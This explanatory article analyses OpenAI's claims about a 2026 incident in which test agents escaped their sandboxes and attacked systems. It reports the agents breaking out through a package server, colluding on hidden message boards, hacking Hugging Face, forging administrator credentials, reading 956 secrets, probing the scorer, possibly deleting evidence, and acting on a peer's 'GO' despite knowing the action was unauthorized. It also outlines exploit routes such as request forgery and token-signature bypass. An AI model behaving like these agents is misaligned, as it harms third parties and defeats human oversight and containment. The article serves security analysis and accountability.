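# Can an AI lab separate its testing conditions from its production systems when it makes security claims?

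## What does a lab claim when it says a test did not reflect production?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before deciding how to release them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing this way broke out of the test and attacked computers belonging to OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI published its full account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on August 26. The report says OpenAI evaluated the models in settings "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments", meaning settings unlike the systems that serve its customers.

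OpenAI gave its reasons in the same passage. The models ran without the protections against hacking that OpenAI builds into its products. They also ran without the products' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The model behind most of the incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

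The models had been working on hacking exercises, with no direct access to the internet. They got online by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a program the test computers used to fetch software. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 19 models in later test runs took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets there.

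OpenAI's answer matters to anyone whose data the company holds. It is harder to interpret than it looks because "production" can mean a set of computers or a set of protections, and a test can resemble production in one sense but not the other.

### Agents, sandboxes and environments

A language model on its own produces text. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. The *harness* is the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer, and gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ a good deal if their harnesses differ.

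An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The July incident grew out of an evaluation called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent has to turn these into a working attack. To prove success, the agent submits a secret string, the flag, which it can read only by running code it has no permission to run. The 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and in the Linux kernel. The best pairing of model and harness in the published results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Code, solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit.

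For hacking exercises, a lab wants an agent to work on a computer that the agent can damage without consequences. The lab therefore uses a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer meant to confine what the agent does. In practice a sandbox has openings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plain-language companion to the technical report, explains that models sometimes had to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet to download them.

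The sandboxes were in OpenAI's *research environment*. A lab's research environment is the computers on which it trains and tests its models, including models it will never release. Its *production environment* is the systems that serve its customers, with the safeguards it has switched on there. The division is not quite complete, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts a stage called internal deployment between research and release to customers.

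A *credential* is a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of permission. Credentials can undo a separation that looks sound on a network diagram. If a system checks only the credential, an agent on a test machine can get in with an engineer's password just as the engineer can.

### Why labs test without safeguards

Labs remove safeguards from capability tests to find out the most that a model can do. AI products usually have classifiers, which are automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If a model fails a hacking task while a classifier is running, the tester cannot tell whether the task was too hard or the classifier got in the way. The distinction matters because an attacker who gets around the classifier can use whatever ability the model has.

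The measured ability then determines how much protection the lab thinks it needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A test that underestimated the model would therefore lead to protections that are too weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the intention not to underestimate a model among their shared features.

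The practice extends beyond the labs. Wang and colleagues, a mostly academic team with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, through programs that give trusted users less restricted models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside their task.

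Testing for a model's maximum capability changes more than the filters. OpenAI let some of its agents reason for much longer than its products allow, and it found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. OpenAI did not list this difference among its reasons for saying the test did not reflect production, although it would have strengthened the case.

This reasoning can justify removing protections that might lower the score, such as classifiers and cautious system prompts, but not leaving out a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person, because the monitor doesn't affect the score unless someone steps in. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on the evaluations in the incident. It now requires them in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, uses tools.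 So the test differed from production partly by design and partly because OpenAI left out a precaution it could have included.

A lab that switches safeguards off for a test also depends more on the sandbox to contain the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports OpenAI's explanation that the usual guardrails were off because the company had intended the models to stay inside a sandbox. By that reasoning, a test environment without production safeguards needs better containment than a product does, so the missing safeguards can't also be a reason to worry less when the containment fails.

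### Four claims in one statement

Every test differs from production somehow. OpenAI made this point itself in a July 2026 post on models that work for long periods, where it wrote that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. The bare statement that a test did not reflect production is therefore nearly always true, and what it is worth depends on which difference the speaker has in mind. A listener could take it in at least four ways. OpenAI does not divide its statement like this, and the labels are this reference's own:

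- the *impact claim*: the incident affected no customer data and no product;
- the *isolation claim*: the test environment had no usable path to production;
- the *safeguards claim*: protections absent from the test would have prevented the conduct in production;
- the *model claim*: the model responsible is not the one customers use.

OpenAI made the impact claim outright in its technical report and repeated it in the companion piece: "This activity had no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability." This is a claim about what happened, and it is true only if no agent read or altered customer data and no product failed or slowed down because of the agents. To know that it is true, a company needs complete records from its production systems for the whole period, kept where the agents could not edit them. The claim does not cover OpenAI's research systems or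 other companies' customers. In July, the agents did reach Hugging Face's production environment, where they ran code on 41 servers.

The impact claim can be true even when the isolation claim is false, because the isolation claim concerns what could have happened. Imagine that an agent in a test comes across the password to a database of customers' conversations. It logs in, reads nothing and goes back to its exercise. No customer has lost anything and every product is running normally. But there was a usable path from the test to production, and another agent that judged the conversations useful for its task could have taken it the next day.

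A clean record in production is therefore weak evidence of isolation. Better evidence would be a full account of the network connections, shared services and credentials that link the test and production environments, followed by serious attempts to cross from one to the other. If there was no usable path, though, nothing that began in the test can have affected customers, so a company that could show isolation would have little need to argue separately about impact.

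OpenAI did not make the isolation claim. It came closest when it described the sandbox as "separate from OpenAI's internal infrastructure" and from the public internet. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) also referred to a "highly isolated environment". These phrases can only describe how OpenAI meant the sandbox to work, because in the same two documents it recounts how agents reached the internet and moved through its research systems. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared copy of Artifactory, which they used to install packages.

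The wording has a second gap, because "internal infrastructure" is not the same as production. Even if the sandbox were perfectly separate from internal infrastructure, a reader would still not know from the sentence about the sandbox how the rest of the research environment connects to production.

OpenAI claimed that its production safeguards would have detected the incident, and implied that the incident would not have happened in a product. The explicit claim is in a heading in the technical report, which states that the guardrails used in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". Detection prevents an incident only if someone is in a position to act on the alert and does so, and OpenAI's own security staff had looked into an alert about the agents in late June and let the evaluation continue. The implication comes from OpenAI's other statements that its production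 systems block dangerous hacking requests before they reach a model, and that its product harness and system prompt make attacks on outside infrastructure much rarer.

That conclusion holds only if the safeguards would recognize this kind of conduct, stop it early enough to matter, and be running for every customer who could set an agent to similar work. OpenAI recommends one safeguard, auto-review, to customers of Codex, its coding product, which suggests that customers can leave it off. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from experiments that it ran after the incident and calls preliminary. Whether production safeguards would have stopped the agents is a separate question.

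OpenAI also claimed outright that the main model did not reflect production, but it made no such claim about the other models. On July 21 OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre ...", which suggests an upcoming product. A week later it added that the second model was an internal-only research prototype, never intended for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In later documents OpenAI also calls this prototype IM1, and METR calls it HPIM.

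The model claim fails for GPT-5.6 Sol because customers use that model. Its part in the attack was smaller, but one agent running on it repeated an exploit that other agents had worked out and got a Hugging Face production server to execute code. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI says these agents, unlike the commercial version, ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. This is the safeguards claim again, and it may well be a good answer. Since the model customers use is the same as the one in the attack, or nearly the same, the reassurance has to come from the protections around it.

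The events of July 19 weaken the model claim further. One of the models that gained administrator access inside OpenAI that day was another internal model, from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next planned release. OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. If the different post-training explains what the model did, the claim holds. But "not the model customers use" then refers to a difference in post-training between two related models, which outsiders can't easily check.

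Set beside these four readings, the grounds that OpenAI gave in August concern only protections and models, not networks, shared services or credentials. OpenAI's later statements follow the same pattern. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, distinguishes research settings from customers' settings on the ground that models in development may not have finished their safety training. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from the same month, attributes the reduced safeguards to the need to test cyber risks fully, and acknowledges in the same sentence that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

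The distinction is easily lost in retelling. Reporting on the August documents for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Avcioglu (2026) wrote in one sentence that OpenAI said the incident had affected no customer data, products or services, and stressed that the testing conditions did not reflect its normal production environment. The summary is accurate, but a reader could easily take the second assurance as the reason for the first and conclude that customers were safe because the test ran somewhere that could not reach them, an isolation claim that OpenAI had not made.

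## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident reach?

Nearly everything outsiders know about the incident's timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report, because METR's investigators looked closely only at July 7 to 13. The account of the July 19 break-in at OpenAI also comes mostly from OpenAI. The company wrote on July 29 that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it validate its understanding of what the models had done in its network.

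### The boundaries OpenAI intended

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, a set of programs isolated from the rest of the machine. It controlled the container's network connections separately and could set different rules for different work. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a filtering service called WebCache.

The containers got software packages through Artifactory so that only that server had to go online. This reduced direct connections to the outside, but it also connected the containers to a machine with internet access. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. METR points out that Artifactory also did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice which packages other agents were fetching.

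The design therefore relied on one server to separate the agents from the internet and from each other. Agents had crossed both boundaries by the end of May.

### Notes and internet access, April to June

The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and left a file behind. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw to leave notes.

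By May 26 agents had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which did have permission to use WebCache, went beyond reading web pages. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed in public, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service for sending further requests. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this is connected to the July compromise, which happened about six weeks later.

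Agents also met outside Artifactory. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not to write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and swapped answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. In the researchers' timeline, the first successful post comes before agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. The researchers think this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

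These early events had little to do with hacking tests, which is easy to miss in OpenAI's summary. The tasks involved spreadsheets and proteins, and the Artifactory notes came from training runs. OpenAI attributes the incident to the reduced safeguards in its cyber evaluations. That is accurate for the last stage, but the message board and the way out to the internet already existed by then. In The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, compared the agents to a pupil who cheats in every class and not only in computer class, and thought this more worrying.

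### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble around May 26, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took over Artifactory. They exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, then created two administrator accounts. By June 29 they were running their own code on the server.

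On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for open network connections on other machines. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not explain this decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. That reasoning would help here. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alerts, which would be understandable, but each ExploitGym task assigns the agent a particular program to attack, and the package server was not that program.

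The run continued until late on July 4, when the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage. On July 5 responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

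According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on June 27. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months of hacking "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing", which understates what OpenAI's staff had noticed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a companion piece published the same day that they "should have".

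The repairs failed within about a day of the restart. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but the new server accepted some requests without any credential, and agents used these to create directories whose names served as messages. The rebuild had also erased the old message board, but not what the main model had learned by training while the board and the internet route were available. OpenAI thinks this training probably made using Artifactory this way more obvious to the model.

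### From the message board to Hugging Face

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that started then, and that about 1,200 of them took part in the main message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to The Business Times. By July 13 the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

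Most of the agents never joined the board, but of the 533 already active on it when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. Agents tended to find the board when they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts this link between impossible tasks and bad behavior among OpenAI's key findings.

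OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says in its technical report that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that prove success. They did not use them, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings, and the attack gained them nothing. METR's explanation also fits later events better, because an agent trying to learn how OpenAI scores the test has a reason to look inside OpenAI.

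On July 9 an agent broke out of its sandbox and gained root access, meaning full control, on the virtual machine that contained it. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to connect directly to the internet, but it then got out through Artifactory, a package server.

Outside OpenAI, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a password, and used it as a base. Modal said its own platform was not affected. The agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

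On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's production servers to disclose its own credentials. Later that day agents were running commands there. Less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single server, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, groups of machines that an operator manages as one. In the end agents

- ran code on 41 production servers and had root access on at least one production machine;
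- collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- changed another private repository and proposed an alteration to its code, which never went into a release.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes Hugging Face's own published reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or packages. The break-in reached many internal credentials, but the damage to customers was narrow, apparently because the agents were looking for something specific.

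Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### July 19: inside OpenAI's research systems

Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems for some time. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with its own. An image is a template for new containers, so if OpenAI's test system had started or restarted a matching container, it could have run the agent's code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On July 13, agents stole the key Artifactory uses to sign credentials and used it to make themselves administrators again.

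OpenAI describes two runs on July 19. In one, agents noticed that the machine running their container was still vulnerable to a recent, publicly known Linux flaw. They adapted an existing exploit for it, gained root on the machine and moved on to other systems connected to it. OpenAI's companion piece stresses that agents got around the sandbox with previously unknown flaws, which are hard for anyone to defend against. That explanation does not cover this step, because the flaw was already public.

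The other run involved the internal model from the Astra family. Earlier agents had left signing-key material and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The agents in this run found both and used them to make a new administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. The earlier agents did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because the key was still valid and other agents could pick it up days later.

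By OpenAI's account, agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster. They obtained access tokens for three services: the store where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys for that environment, the system that controls cloud permissions, and the system that automatically builds and installs software. They also created public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines.

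OpenAI's timeline gives times for much of this.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's access rights |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen tokens to list and read 956 secrets, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a worker machine in the cluster |
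| 16:35 | Agents start a container with special privileges and soon afterwards attach a copy of a worker machine's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory |
| 16:50–17:00 | An agent replaces parts of the software that runs its own live test |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a hacking exercise in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and OpenAI says nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The agents read the secrets two hours and forty minutes later, and another three hours passed before anyone began stopping the runs. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts from its new reasoning monitors unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes. A similar rule for this alert would have stopped the runs about two hours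 before the agents read the secrets.

The timeline's 17:11 entry records a "cleanup" and the deletion of containers and disks that the agents had created, but OpenAI does not say who did it. Responders had not yet started to stop the runs, so it may well have been the agents. If so, they removed some of the evidence of what they had done.

Early on July 20, responders shut down six containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. They also began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI only then connected its agents to the attack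 it had asked about three days earlier.

OpenAI's August report may not list everything the agents reached on July 19. On November 19, almost three months after OpenAI published the report, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that "We finally know the extent of what happened on July 19," which implies that earlier accounts were incomplete.

### Later disclosures

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, places the incident in a longer series. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

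OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the state disagrees and cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI's statement and the state's example are compatible, since a break-in at a government website can be serious without being as extensive as the one in July. But the June break-in means that the agents were entering outside organizations' systems before the ExploitGym restart, and the July incident alone does not show how far OpenAI's research agents had reached.

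The complaint also describes an episode on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its research security. An agent running on an unidentified internal model allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.

### What OpenAI says the agents did not reach

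OpenAI's main assurance is the impact claim, and nothing in the published chronology contradicts it. Every OpenAI system that the technical report identifies as compromised belongs to the research environment or to the cloud services that support it. OpenAI also gives a narrower assurance that none of the attempts it observed to falsify agents' actions changed the logs visible to its graders and monitors.

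OpenAI's report names no OpenAI production system that the agents entered. Among its lessons, OpenAI writes that the agents "moved laterally through production environments", but that description fits Hugging Face, so it is probably loose wording and not an admission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that agents obtained administrator-level access to "critical systems", a term that could also describe a research cluster that serves no customers.

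OpenAI is less specific about the services around the cluster. It describes the load balancers as "potentially exposing a limited subset" of internal infrastructure to internet traffic, but does not say how long they were up or whether anyone outside connected through them. The Indian Express reports that the stolen credentials exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. That may be right, but OpenAI's wording describes a possible exposure, not a known leak.

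The records behind the impact claim may be unreliable because credentials for the monitoring tool were stolen. OpenAI does not say whether those credentials would have let an agent switch off a sensor or alter its records, or whether the tool also monitors production systems. If the tool covers only research systems, the theft has little bearing on the claim about customers.

The largest gap concerns the 956 secrets. OpenAI identifies a few and does not say what the rest would open. In its timeline, it reports that agents tested their access to the cloud identity system and to the code that sets up infrastructure, but it does not give the results. Its account of the containment covers the rebuilt cluster and the deleted accounts but does not mention replacing the secrets, which a company would normally do after such a theft. OpenAI also does not say whether any of the secrets worked in production.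 If even one did, the agents had a way into production on July 19.

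## How can shared services and credentials connect a test to production?

An agent may be able to reach production from a test environment even if the company has blocked every direct connection between them. It could take over a server that both environments use, or find a key in the test environment that also works in production. Anyone judging an isolation claim therefore has to trace these indirect routes as well as check the direct connections.

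### A path through six systems

A test is separate from production if no one who controls a test system could use it, directly or through other systems, to take over a production system or to read or change what it holds. This can be checked by drawing an arrow from each system to every other system it gives such access to, then following the arrows from the test systems to see whether any lead to production.

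Public access doesn't count as a path from a test to production. An agent that gets onto the internet can open ChatGPT's website, but so can anyone else, and OpenAI has to protect its products against strangers anyway.

Suppose a company's research environment contains a test machine where an agent works, a package store, a build server that assembles software, and a research cluster. The production environment contains a deployment server, which installs new versions of the product, and a customer database. A firewall blocks all traffic from the test machine to production.

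```
test machine → package store → build server → deployment server → customer database
                                    ↓
                             research cluster
```

The test machine downloads packages from the store, and a flaw in the store's software lets the agent take it over. The build server installs packages from the same store, so it will run a package that the agent has altered. On the build server, the agent finds the key that installs software on the research cluster. An engineer once set up the deployment server to accept the same key, and the firewall lets the build server contact the deployment server to check the product's version number. The agent can now replace the product's software with its own and use it to read the customer database, even though the test machine has never contacted production.

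| Change | What the agent can still take over or read | Is the test separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the deployment server a different key | Package store, build server, research cluster | Yes |
| Give the test machine a package store that nothing else uses | That store only | Yes |
| Stop the research cluster from accepting the key | Package store, build server, deployment server, customer database | No |
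| Cut the package store's internet connection | All five other systems | No |

Cutting the internet connection protects other companies from the agent, but not this company's own customers. A statement that a test had no internet access is therefore not evidence that the test was separate from production.

Suppose the deployment server also installs packages from the shared store. There are then two paths, and using a different key closes only the one through the build server. Of the repairs in the table, only the separate package store closes both. Real networks have far more than six systems, so a company that closes one path may have others. Establishing an isolation claim means accounting for every path, because a single open one refutes it.

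### Which arrows belong on the map

Whether an agent can use a link between test and production depends on its abilities. A sandbox usually has an allowlist, a list of the destinations it may contact. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that an allowlist "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over." GitLab sells software-development tools and has an interest in the subject, but the July incident supports this warning.

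The July agents found several flaws in Artifactory that nobody had reported, and GitLab notes that they did so without access to Artifactory's source code. Leaving a connection off a company's map because the service has no known flaws was more reasonable when finding a new one took a skilled person weeks. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as though it faced the public internet.

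A map drawn on that principle will include some paths that no agent could follow. For a company testing how well its models hack, including them is better than missing a path that an agent could follow, because the test is meant to find which flaws the model can exploit.

### What different findings would show

The table applies the definition to eight kinds of link. A finding refutes the isolation claim if it shows a complete path to production, whether or not an agent used it. A finding weakens the claim if it shows only part of a path, or if it means the company can't rule one out.

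| Link | Would refute the isolation claim | Would only weaken it | Would be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network routes | A server that the agent can control can get into a private production service | The server can contact the service, but nobody has found a way in | Both environments can open the same public website |
| Valid credentials | A credential within the agent's reach opens a production system that the agent can contact | The company cannot say what a stolen credential opens | The credential opens only the test itself |
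| Shared identity systems | The agent can give itself an identity that production accepts | The agent has an ordinary account on a system that serves both environments | The environments use the same product but trust different signing keys |
| Shared hosts | The agent controls a machine that also runs customers' work | The agent escapes onto a machine whose other workloads the company has not identified | Both environments rent separate machines from one cloud company |
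| Package and image stores | The agent can alter a file that production installs without checking it | The agent altered files and no record shows who downloaded them | Production gets the same public package from its own store |
| Build pipelines | The agent can alter software that goes to production without an effective check | The agent holds a build credential with unknown permissions | The pipeline builds only disposable test containers |
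| Monitoring and administration tools | The agent can use the tool to run commands in production | The agent can delete or falsify the tool's records | The agent can only submit logs from its own machine |
| Staff or agents with access to both sides | The test agent can get one of them to act for it in production | One of them reads material that the test agent can write | An employee uses separate accounts, and the test never handles the production one |

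Network routes are harder to list than they look, because an agent can get a server to send requests to systems that the agent can't reach directly. The July agents used this technique, called server-side request forgery, to reach the internet through Artifactory. The technique can also reach internal services. According to OpenAI's timeline, on June 12 an agent made Artifactory send a request to one of its own internal interfaces and return the response. The response revealed only a version number, but a company checking for paths would have to find out which other internal services would have answered Artifactory.

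An altered package or image can reach production from a store even if a firewall blocks every connection the store tries to open to production, because production opens the connection when it downloads. On July 9, for example, an agent attacked Artifactory's image cache with a request that Artifactory read one way when it chose where to save the image and another way when it chose what to download. Artifactory therefore fetched the agent's image from an outside account and saved it under the name of a trusted image. A system that requests the trusted image by name would get the agent's image instead, but a system that requests it by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents would reject the substitute.

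OpenAI does not say whether any production system, or any system that builds production software, also downloaded from this Artifactory server. The answer would show whether the July 9 attack endangered only the test or could also have reached customers.

Containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program in one container take over the host and everything else running on it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, summarizes this as "Containers don't contain." On July 19, agents used a kernel flaw to get from an Artifactory container to its host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach anything else on the host.

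A flaw in an identity system, which decides who users are and what they may do, can turn a limited credential into a powerful one. Artifactory's access tokens list their holder's permissions and carry a digital signature meant to show that nobody has changed them. GitLab explains that the function for renewing tokens did not check the signature. An agent took a read-only token, changed its permission to administrator and submitted it for renewal. Artifactory returned a properly signed administrator token. If a production system had trusted tokens from that server, the agents could have used their shared credential to gain access to it.

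Build pipelines run code automatically, often before anyone has approved it. When agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, the proposal alone started the repository's automatic checks, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. Requiring a person to approve every release would not have prevented this. If the machine running such checks also holds keys for releasing software, an agent can look for them without getting its change approved.

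Monitoring tools need access to every machine they watch, and some let an administrator run commands on all of them. OpenAI's technical report recommends extra protection against attacks on the "control environment itself", which seems right given that the July agents obtained credentials for its monitoring sensors. Those credentials may only have let a sensor send its logs, which would have made them little use for reaching another machine.

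Agents can also create new links after a company has mapped its systems. On July 19, agents set up load balancers that could have connected the internet to internal machines. An agent with such control over a cloud account might also be able to open a route to production, so the map has to include the changes an agent could make as well as the existing links.

The last link in the table is easy to miss because it doesn't require a stolen password. OpenAI acknowledged in November that when it deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. Such an agent might read a file or message written by an agent in a test and act on it. The July agents were easy to influence through messages. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with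 a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorization and went ahead. If an internal agent with access to production code were as trusting, a note from a test agent could connect the test to production.

### Credentials seen, valid and used

Reports of a breach often say that an attacker "accessed" credentials. This can mean that an agent saw a credential, saw one that was valid in production, or used one there. These facts come from different records and are relevant to different claims.

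The log of a password store records which secrets an agent read, but not which systems those secrets open. For the 956 secrets read on July 19, the published record therefore establishes only that agents saw them. To find out whether a secret was valid in production, the company has to check it against its production systems as they were on the day of the theft. If the company checked only after replacing its passwords, it would find no working secrets, even if all of them had worked the day before.

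A valid credential refutes the isolation claim only if the agent could also connect from somewhere the credential is accepted. Many databases accept a password only from certain machines, so an agent that has the password but controls none of those machines cannot use it to log in.

A company can check production's login records to see whether an agent used a credential there. If an agent did log in, the isolation claim is false, and the company has to establish what the agent did before it can make the impact claim. The agent may have done little harm, because credentials differ in what they permit. At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a production server and used them to read information about that server. When it tried to list the rest of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, Hugging Face's access rules denied both requests.

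Signing keys don't fit this scheme well because someone who steals one can make new credentials that aren't on any list of stolen secrets, as agents did with Artifactory's key. Long-lived tokens can also remain valid after a company responds to an incident. According to OpenAI's timeline, on July 9 Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in. Agents failed to turn these into administrator tokens, but if a company responded to such an incident only by changing its passwords, the tokens could keep working until they expired.

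### What security standards require

Established standards already require companies to separate testing from production, though mostly to guard against other dangers. *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control called CM-4(1) for systems where a breach would do the most harm. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Separate Test Environments*, an organization must try out changes in a separate test environment before making them in the operational environment (NIST's term for production).

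NIST allows the separation to be physical or logical, so software may enforce it on shared equipment. Either way, test activities must not affect operations, and operational information must not pass into the test by accident. The second requirement covers a danger that the path definition leaves out. If a company copies customers' records onto a test machine, an agent can read them without reaching production.

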